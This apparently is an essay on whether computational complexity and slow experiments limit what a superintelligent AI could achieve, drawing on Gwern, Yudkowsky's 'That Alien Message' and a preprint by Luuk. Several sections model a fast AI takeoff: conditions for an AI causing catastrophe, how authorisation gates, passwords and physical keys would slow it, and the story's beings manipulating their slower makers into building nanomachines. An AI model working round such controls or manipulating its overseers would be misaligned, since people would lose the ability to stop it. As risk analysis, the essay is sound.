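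If all of these premises were true, even the most capable AI would change very little. Naam claims less than this. He thinks human-level digital minds are possible and would be "a big deal", but not a sudden one. Gwern considers each premise questionable or false.

### Typical problems are easier than the worst ones

A problem counts as NP-hard because of its worst cases, and the cases people need to solve are often much easier. In the problem called *3-SAT*, a computer has to set switches on or off to satisfy many conditions, each involving at most three switches. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ possible settings. Gwern cites a planning program that solves a closely related kind of problem. It found a plan for a task with nearly 20 million switches and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time it took to translate the task into this form. The number of possible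 settings has about six million digits, but the program didn't have to try many of them because the conditions in practical planning tasks tend to have a regular structure that a good method can use.

People who design ciphers try to remove any such structure. If they succeed, even a superintelligence can only guess, like the burglar facing a random safe code. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion a second would need about 11 trillion years to get through them all. But nobody has proved that ciphers are as hard to break as their designers assume.

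Attackers can also avoid a hard problem instead of solving it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them and tapped companies' private cables. It could also get keys by subpoena or burglary. None of these methods requires a breakthrough in mathematics, but most require agents, money or legal authority. Similarly, a warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor to help a robot that navigates badly.

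### Nearly perfect answers are often cheap

Many practical problems don't need the best answer. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A company that spent $1 million following that tour would save at most $474 by switching to the shortest one.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes work on a smaller tour, through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so the possible saving was less than a hundredth of one per cent. Researchers needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single processor, to prove that Helsgaun's route was already the shortest.

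These cases count against the claim that hard problems stop an agent from getting good results. But they also suggest that a superintelligence would have little to gain on a task where ordinary software already comes within 0.05% of the best route. Gwern answers that even small savings can matter, since a shipping company's profits may be only a few per cent of its revenue. If its costs are 97% of revenue, cutting them by 1% raises its profit by about a third. That gives the company a good reason to want better software, but improving a route already within 0.05% of the best would save at most a twentieth as much.

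For some problems, even a good approximation may be hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the answer that one of the standard methods gives. A computer had checked the proof using Lean, a language for verifying proofs step by step, but apparently nobody yet understood it. This limit, too, concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't conflict with the excellent tours that people find in practice.

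### Faster machines and better ideas

Complexity theory describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, and leaves out how fast each step runs. Gwern points out that good programming and specialised chips can speed up the same method by several orders of magnitude. He argues that an agent with this speedup could handle problems several times as large. Whether this is true depends on how steeply the work grows with the size of the problem.

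| Work needed for size n | What a million times more computing buys |
|---|---|
| n² | Problems 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | Problems 100 times as large |
| 2^n | Problems with 20 more elements |

Gwern is right about the first two. For the last, an agent that could manage 50 elements can now manage 70, which is close to what the sceptics expect.

A better method can extend a search beyond what a faster machine could reach. Replacing a method that takes 2^n steps with one that takes 1.3^n lets the same computer handle problems about 2.6 times as large. Similarly, ideal pruning in chess doubles the depth of the search by reducing the effective number of options per half-move from 35 to about 6.

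Neural networks narrow the search further. After millions of practice games, a network can pick out a few promising moves and estimate who is winning without playing the game to the end. If it narrows the choice to three moves each time, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets the program search 6.3 half-moves deeper. The network may discard the best move, which exact pruning never does, but the results in chess and Go suggest that this risk is usually worth taking. Gwern notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, rose in the rankings as its network got slightly better at predicting the next move, since small edges add up over a game.

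New ideas may also overturn a limit that researchers have assumed. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the work needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches, whatever method one uses. Hundreds of later studies relied on this conjecture, known as the exponential time hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. If they are right, the work for large enough problems with n switches can grow as b^n, with b as close to 1 as anyone likes.

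Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review of the claims with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. The Turkish technology site Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic also states in its paper that the result has no bearing on solving such problems in practice. A method that is faster on enormous problems can still be slower on every problem people actually have. Williams asked OpenAI whether the result threatened encryption, and the company was reasonably confident that it didn't. The result also doesn't settle P versus NP.

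AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of new limits. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement in November 2026 of a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of what a neural network does. Doubling the side of two very large square matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, and by 7 with the method that Volker Strassen found in the late 1960s. If the proof is correct, that figure can be brought down to about 4.8 (2^(9/4)), but no agent, however intelligent, could bring it lower.

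### What happened to protein folding

One of Naam's examples of a stubborn problem was protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does in the body depends on that shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to search.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. It had learned from shapes that biologists had already measured and from comparisons between related proteins, and it neither searched all the shapes nor solved the Schrödinger equation. Biologists didn't need the exact calculation to get these predictions, though Naam was right that it is intractable.

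AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded shape but not how the chain folds into it, and it is less useful for proteins that have no fixed shape or keep changing shape. Naam also mentioned simulating how drugs behave inside the body, which is much harder to learn from examples, partly because researchers have far fewer measurements of it.

### How much more computing buys

Language models can use extra computing power on a question by writing out longer chains of reasoning or by making many attempts. How much the extra attempts help depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and a program can check the results. Ten attempts then have about a 10% chance of producing a right answer, a hundred have a 63% chance, and a thousand almost always produce one. Further attempts add almost nothing. But if the chance per attempt is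 one in a billion, even a thousand attempts hardly help, and the model has to get better at choosing what to try.

Mathematics suits this approach because Lean can check the answers. OpenAI reports that its model produced the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October 2026 and that the Lean check was complete a day later. Tamindir reports that Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, expected the proof to survive, but that people still have to confirm that the statement checked in Lean is the one claimed in the paper. Theorem proving is on Gwern's list of tasks that the sceptical argument treats as too hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can find every proof of moderate length, but a model doesn't need such a method to find some important proofs before specialists do.

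The returns to training are harder to interpret. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers have been able to predict how a model's performance improves with computing power over limited ranges. The curves rise steeply and eventually flatten, and some become inaccurate when researchers extend them too far. But a flat curve on a test may only mean the test has become too easy, since no model can score more than 100%.

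Cheaper computing partly makes up for diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing for a fixed AI task becomes at least four times cheaper each year, through better hardware and more efficient algorithms. If this continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Every five years, the same budget would buy a thousand times as much computing, enough for a brute-force chess program to search 1.9 half-moves further ahead. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced systems may need much more computing, and that in cybersecurity the attackers and defenders may both use the savings to run more AI.

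### What complexity theory rules out

If P does not equal NP, no agent, whether a person or a superintelligence, can have a fast method that gives the exact answer to every large instance of an NP-hard problem. That would not determine how far one of them can outdo the other, because both have to rely on shortcuts and one may have much better shortcuts. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that robots in an uprising wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than the ones people inherited from evolution.

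Gwern also compares animal brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a mouse about 71 million, but the cat isn't eleven times as good at solving problems. People have 86 billion neurons, and they have transformed the planet even though each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before. The comparison shows that brains can have huge effects on the world despite diminishing returns. It is weaker as a forecast for AI, because people also owe their success to hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

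Benthall suggests looking for the limit in data instead. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, but its accuracy cannot be better than perfect and its hardware limits its speed. He concludes that rewriting its own algorithms would not improve it much. This doesn't follow, since a system may be far from perfect accuracy at the start. He argues more convincingly that a system has to interact with the world to get new data. AlphaZero could generate its own data by playing chess against itself, whereas AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of human laboratory work.

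## How far can thinking replace experiments?

A more capable system than AlphaFold 2 might have needed fewer laboratory measurements of proteins, but it would still have needed some. The *experimental bottleneck* is the time and cost of the real-world tests that new knowledge requires, however good the reasoning. How much this bottleneck would limit a capable AI depends on how many tests reasoning can replace and how long the rest take.

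### What a test can teach

Suppose one of a million compounds kills a certain bacterium, but chemists don't know which. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average. They could instead put half the compounds into one dish with the bacteria. If the bacteria die, the right compound is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 20 tests are enough, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

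Clever planning saves nearly all the work here, but it can't reduce the number of tests below 20. Nineteen yes/no tests can turn out in only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways, too few to distinguish a million possibilities. To use fewer tests, the chemists need more information. If earlier research rules out all but 1,000 compounds, ten tests are enough. A single test with about 1,000 distinguishable results could also replace ten yes/no tests.

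Most real tests are noisy, which raises the number of observations. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients differ from one another. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, a trial needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

patients in each of two groups, one that takes the drug and one that doesn't. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the drug does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With d = 0.1, n is about 1,570. With d = 1, it is about 16.

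An AI can't change this formula, but it might find drugs with a larger d. Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether they work. He writes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked much better, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thinks two months might have been enough.

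Better planning can also reduce noise. If measurements taken before treatment explain half the variation in results, the trial needs only half as many patients. But a drug that takes two years to work needs a two-year trial, whether it has 16 patients or 1,570, unless researchers know an early sign that predicts the later result. Amodei guesses that ageing research may most need reliable signs of this kind. Researchers would still have to check them against how long people live.

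### How much can an observer learn from very little data?

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008, argues that people badly underestimate how much an intelligent observer could learn from a few observations. In the story, stars start to flicker, one each second, in what turns out to be a code. Humanity, whose average IQ in this world is 140, receives about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half and then nothing for ten years. Scientists work out that the bits may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Over the following ages, people deduce the physics and psychology of the senders, who are slow and not very bright. They talk their way onto the senders' internet and persuade one of them to mix the contents of some vials, which produces tiny machines. For the senders, all this takes three days from their first attempt at conversation.

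Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data limits how much can be learned, since each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit is very high, because twenty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a single webcam frame contains several million bits.

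Most of those bits repeat one another or have nothing to do with gravity. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a long reply by a computational physicist, centres on this point. After 2,000 frames of a falling apple, the next frame adds almost no information. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay gives about a tenth of this, but the error doesn't affect its argument.) A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

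Evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get. It came from centuries of observations of Mercury, whose orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and from photographs of starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse. The physicist opens the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass and invites the reader to work out how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. The physicist later reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

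One reader replied that general relativity predicts almost exactly the same motion for a falling apple as Newton's theory does. A superintelligence might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's, even though they are much harder to compute with, and would then have no reason to consider Newton's first. This is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, because he claimed only that the AI would have the theory in mind. But to use a theory, an agent needs to know whether it is true, and that requires observations such as Mercury's orbit. In the story, too, years of thought leave two rival theories of the first message, and the first 128 bits of the second message show which is better. The third message then forces physicists to make major changes to the winning theory.

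A real AI would start with far more than three frames, as the physicist admits, because it could read most of what people have discovered. Some important inventions may already follow from results that nobody has put together. Amodei points to CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. Luuk's opposing example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't know existed until they detected it with an accelerator in 2012. Better reasoning might have greatly shortened the delay with CRISPR, but it could have shortened the wait for the Higgs boson only by getting the accelerator built sooner.

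### How much faster could research go?

Amodei lists five things that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Biology faces the first three at once. Cells take days to grow, and animal experiments can take months. The data rarely isolate the effect a biologist is studying from thousands of others, partly because so many of the body's chemical processes affect one another.

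He still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Major discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering cells, come perhaps once a year and arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks better researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that many could have come years earlier, and that successful projects often began with little money.

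This evidence is suggestive, but each part has another explanation. Scientists who make one great discovery also get bigger laboratories and better students, which help them make the next. CRISPR's promise is easy to see in hindsight, but biologists in the 1980s had thousands of other bacterial curiosities to choose from. A more capable researcher might have picked it out sooner, but would probably have spent time on some of the others too.

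Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean going at least 100 times as fast as today. He argues that experiments have a fixed delay and that researchers have to repeat them some "irreducible" number of times. If each discovery takes five successive rounds of experiments, each lasting six months, no number of laboratories can finish one within a year, but a thousand laboratories working in parallel can finish a thousand in two and a half years.

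Faster thinking can shorten a project, but not the time spent waiting for experimental results. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for results. A machine that thinks instantly would finish in four years, or 2.5 times as fast. If it also chose its experiments well enough to skip three quarters of them, it would finish in one year. So most of the gain from a very capable researcher may come from needing fewer experiments.

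### Does skill also need practice?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the agent would lack skill as well as facts about the world, because people and machines get good at most things only by practising on real problems. Reed therefore disagrees with the many people in the field who expect that AI systems, once they can do AI research, will soon make themselves superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre.

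AI systems are unusually good at programming, he argues, because the internet is full of finished programs. For most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Training a system on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He notes that Anthropic's model Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. To show how little there is to learn from in most jobs, he guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching a model to program would have taken AI companies tens of billions of hours of human work.

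Reed argues that better AI systems' ability to learn from fewer examples won't help when there are no examples at all. He doesn't think the AI could simulate them either, because it couldn't tell whether it was really improving. Even in programming, he notes, a project's maintainers would reject almost half of the changes that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. A system trained against such graders may get better at scoring well without getting better at the job. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Sometimes there is nothing to simulate yet, as when customers' preferences become known only once they choose.

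The point about customers is strong, but few skills have to be learned from scratch. Someone who has played many board games needs only a few rounds to become decent at a new one. An AI with a good general method of learning might pick up a new trade in the same way once somebody let it try. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could find the best method of learning without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they already have problems from mathematics, science, games and programming, and a method that works on all of these has a fair chance of working on other kinds of problem. He also accepts that AI companies can get practice by deploying their systems or building their own businesses, so his argument is mainly about how quickly and secretly a superintelligence could arise.

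A review of many studies, which Sotala cites in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, found that practice contributes more to performance in more predictable activities. In the least predictable ones, both people and machines should learn slowly from experience, but a machine could get much more experience by running many copies of itself. A thousand copies that each carried out one negotiation a day would have 30,000 negotiations to learn from after a month, more than most people have in a career. This requires a way to combine what the copies learn, and enough people willing to negotiate with them.

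### Luuk's model of intelligence and experiments

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, modeled the experimental bottleneck mathematically in a preprint. Luuk defines one system as more intelligent than another if more of its hypotheses pass a test when both have the same knowledge and amount of computing. This definition separates reasoning from knowledge. Luuk argues that Archimedes may have been as clever as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity without the mathematics and measurements of the following two thousand years.

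In the model, an agent chooses hypotheses to test from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. With probability β it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

If two agents have intelligence β₁ and β₂ and their tests take equally long, the first finds its next productive hypothesis faster by a factor of

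M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are productive, M is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, because even random choices often work. If one in a hundred is productive, M is 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M approaches an upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

The preprint applies this to a *fast takeoff*, in which an AI gains catastrophic power within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk breaks the idea into six conditions:

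- A superintelligent AI exists.
- It either has all the knowledge it needs for a catastrophe or lacks some of it.
- If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly.
- It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
- The knowledge and the control together make it able to carry the catastrophe out.
- It quickly uses this ability.

Together these conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, although Luuk notes that a catastrophe could also happen by accident or more slowly. An AI that had to invent a new physical technology would usually fail the third condition, because the experiments take months or years. An AI would do better if a dangerous system already existed and was protected by a single password, or if everything it needed to learn and do were digital.

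### Digital, physical and gated settings

To test these ideas, Luuk simulated agents searching through 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after making others. In the digital and physical settings, there were also nine useless hypotheses for every possible discovery. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. Some versions added ten *gates*, important steps at which the agent had to wait for authorisation. A gate took 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that agents took to make every discovery they could.

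| Setting | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, three useless hypotheses for each possible discovery | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

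Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff, who need the AI to be both much faster than people and fast in absolute terms. The AI finishes easy work quickly, but so does everyone else. Its lead is large on hard work, mostly because the ordinary agent slows down. For example, adding useless hypotheses in the first two settings raises the AI's speed-up over the ordinary agent from 1.8 to 7.5, while the AI's own time hardly changes. Hard problems in the physical world also tend to require slow tests.

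Luuk acknowledges that the dilemma disappears in the digital setting, because the AI there is both quick and far ahead. In the physical setting, whether the dilemma holds depends on how long a test takes. The superintelligent agent needs 979 units of time, about as long as ten tests. That is about ten months if a test takes a month, but about ten days if a test takes a day, which is a fast takeoff by Luuk's definition.

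The slowness of physical tests also barely affects the AI's lead. The AI is 8.9 times as fast as people in the physical setting and 8.6 times as fast in the digital one, because people have to wait for the same experiments. Slow experiments give people more time to notice what the AI is doing and respond. But in a long race to develop a new technology, an AI that needs one year when its rivals need nine would still win easily.

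The gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, as Luuk concludes, but they also lengthen the AI's lead. In the digital setting, they make the AI take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But they add 41 units to the AI's time and 56 to the ordinary agent's, so the AI's lead grows from about 80 units to about 95. In the physical setting, it grows from about 7,800 to about 8,200. If an AI and its human rivals faced the same gates, the gates would not help the humans catch up. They would help if they applied only to the AI, or if somebody used the delay to look at what it was doing and stop it. The model leaves out the possibility of stopping the AI, because every gate eventually opens.

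### Where the ceiling comes from

The preprint's boldest claim is that the ratio of two agents' intelligence limits the advantage of the more intelligent one, regardless of how difficult the task is. This is mathematically true, but the size of the limit depends on an assumption. The measure of intelligence, β, is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. Luuk sets it at 0.1 for ordinary agents, which means that even an agent with a β of 1 can be at most ten times as fast. The right value for people has not been measured. If it were 0.01, the limit would be 100, and if it were 0.001, the limit would be 1,000. Luuk also simulated much less intelligent agents, and in the physical setting the superintelligent agent was 55 times as fast as those with a β of 0.009 and 82 times as fast as those with a β of 0.0009.

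People's β probably also varies with the problem. A chemist who knows a reaction well may usually pick the right temperature, but nobody has much chance of picking the right molecule from the roughly 10³³ that might make useful drugs. Suppose people's β falls to 0.001 on a hard problem where only one hypothesis in 10,000 is productive. An AI with a β of 0.9 is about 820 times as fast as people. The problem may also be hard for the AI, but even with a β of only 0.1, it is about 90 times as fast. Luuk rightly says that a perfect score would require knowing the results before running the tests. This limits how high the AI can score, but the ratio of their speeds depends just as much on how low people score.

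Raising β from 0.9 to 1 speeds the agent up by at most 12% in the simulations, because an agent that already chooses correctly nine times out of ten can't become much more than 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast by choosing correctly every time. Luuk takes the small gain as a sign that further intelligence would add little. But to gain more, the agent would have to change the tests themselves, which the model doesn't allow.

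### More informative, parallel and simulated tests

Luuk says the model's strongest assumption is that each test takes a fixed amount of resources, and grants that it leaves out new instruments. Suppose an agent needs ten tests that take 100 units each, or 1,000 in total. If it first uses 300 units to build and check an instrument that cuts each test to 20, the total falls to 500. For a hundred tests, the total would fall from 10,000 to 2,300. Luuk objects that a new method is itself a hypothesis that somebody has to test. That is true, but the method only needs testing once. Many of the discoveries that Amodei considers most important in biology are better tools, such as genome sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about two decades.

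An agent could also get more from each test. Luuk expects only a small gain from this, since the best agent in the simulations already wastes almost no tests. But the model requires a separate test for every discovery. In the chemists' first dish, one result gave information about a million compounds. If an experiment could settle five of the agent's hypotheses together, both the minimum number of tests and the number wasted would fall.

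The chemists can also save time by running the tests in parallel. They can give each compound a different number written with 20 zeros and ones, then put every compound whose first digit is 1 into the first dish, every compound whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on. The dishes in which the bacteria die show which digits of the right compound's number are 1. The chemists still run 20 tests, but all of them together take only as long as one.

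However, parallel testing partly replaces intelligence. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive and a laboratory can run 1,000 tests at once, even an agent that picks at random will almost certainly find a productive one in the first round. A far more capable agent with the same laboratory may find better hypotheses, but it won't finish the round any sooner. Luuk similarly argues that if testing were cheap and fast, brute force would dominate and intelligence would add less. The advantage would then go to whoever had the most laboratories, and an AI would need somebody's money or permission to use them.

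Parallel tests are less useful when each experiment depends on the result of the last. An agent can run the follow-up tests for every possible result at once, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of steps. With yes/no results, covering three steps takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests instead of three, and covering ten steps takes 1,023 instead of ten. This approach fails if a later experiment needs a material that only an earlier one can produce.

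Even an unreliable simulation can save most of the laboratory work. Suppose one compound in 10,000 works, and a simulation approves 90% of those that work and 1% of those that don't. Out of a million compounds, it approves 90 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones. Chemists who test only the approved compounds need about 112 laboratory tests for each success instead of 10,000. But somebody has to learn from real experiments how often the simulation is wrong, and the simulation can't reveal anything that doesn't follow from what its makers put into it. Nobody could have discovered how gravity works by studying a simulated apple, because it falls however its programmers made it fall. Simulation is therefore most useful where scientists already know the basic rules but find the consequences hard to work out, as in much of engineering.

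### Restricting control or intelligence

Luuk argues from all this that governments and companies should worry less about how intelligent an AI is than about what it knows and what it can do. The preprint expresses an agent's competence as

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions open to the agent, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three terms stand for making new discoveries, following known procedures and simply having power. The formula is the same as C(1 + K + IK). Doubling control therefore always doubles competence, while even with complete knowledge, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 only raises the bracket from 2 to 3. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device and not a measured law, so it can't count as evidence that control matters most. That conclusion is already in the way the formula is written.

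The simulations don't clearly support it either. In the digital setting, adding gates raises the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 units to 51.5, but replacing it with the ordinary agent raises the time to 90. In the physical setting, gates add about 870 units and lower intelligence adds almost 7,800. Luuk acknowledges that lowering intelligence delays progress in every setting, but gives good practical reasons, independent of the model, for not relying on it. If an AI is improving itself quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it is improving slowly, there is also time to restrict its access. A less intelligent system is less useful, so somebody else would build the intelligent one. An unintelligent system with too much control can still do great harm.

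The recommendations are mostly ordinary security practice. AI developers should limit their systems to giving advice by default, and require explicit approval, limits on speed and records for anything more. Governments should require audits of what an AI connected to infrastructure can do, and require several people and physical devices such as keys for critical actions. Operators of infrastructure should divide up dangerous knowledge so that no single break-in reveals all of it.

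To exploit a flaw in a complex system, a superintelligence would have to find it, get the necessary information and access, and act before anyone responded. How hard that is depends on the system. Some people think every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, and Luuk accepts that if this were true, restricting control would be futile and everything would depend on the AI's goals. Digital systems worry Luuk most because an AI could find and exploit a flaw in them at the speed of a computer. The preprint therefore advises their designers to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a person to turn a key before a large transfer of money goes through. This would also delay legitimate users, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to gradually remove such delays.

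## How much real-world effect have recent gains in AI capability had?

If slow tests limit what a capable AI can achieve, recent gains in capability should have had their largest effects where people can check results quickly and cheaply. A computer can check every step of a proof, and a programmer can test a program in minutes. But a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and a company may need a year's accounts to tell whether a new tool has paid for itself.

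The evidence as of November 2026 broadly follows this order, but a slow or unpredictable environment is only one possible reason for a small effect. Companies may be slow to adopt AI, a study may have used models much weaker than current ones, or the researchers may have measured the wrong thing.

### Mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced the disproof of the 80-year-old geometry conjecture that Barak discusses. It published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, and 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results, on 6 October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

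The number of problems the model failed to solve matters too. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that AI's best mathematical results are impressive, but that it is hard to tell how common such successes are without knowing how many problems were attempted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one problem, the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing for about 9% of them. That figure is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI chose both the problems and the results.

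Some of the results are wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one paper and two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that only about a third of the results came with formal proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians will probably find more errors among the rest.

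In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a formal proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The problem is probably solved, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

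The model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. People are taking much longer to understand such work. Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the model's proof unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work.

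Proof checking, meanwhile, keeps getting faster. In September, Anthropic's AI agents needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in November the company said they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians can now rely on the classification with more confidence.

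Few of these results have changed anything outside mathematics. Most pure mathematics done by people has no practical use within a few months either, so the delay is little evidence about AI in particular. Still, a large gain in capability, in the field where results are easiest to check, has so far given nobody much influence over anything else.

### From writing code to shipping software

Software goes through more steps between someone writing code and people using it. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. They combine these into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the main program. Eventually they publish a new version, called a release.

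*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affected each step for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, to agents that complete tasks on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

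| What the developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link in the process, which is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other.

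A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how severe this is. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = [½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by a million raises output by 26%, which is the most that adding code alone can achieve. Doubling both the code and H doubles output.

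This ceiling comes from how people currently make software, and a more capable AI might remove it by reviewing code too. It would only need to be reliable enough for companies to let it approve changes, which doesn't require better forecasts or faster experiments. The argument that human review limits AI is therefore stronger for today's systems than for highly capable ones.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. New apps increased in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people are just slow to discover them. People also have limited time to spend on their phones, so if every app became twice as good, total use might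 barely change, even though users would be better off.

### What happened when a company tried to double its output

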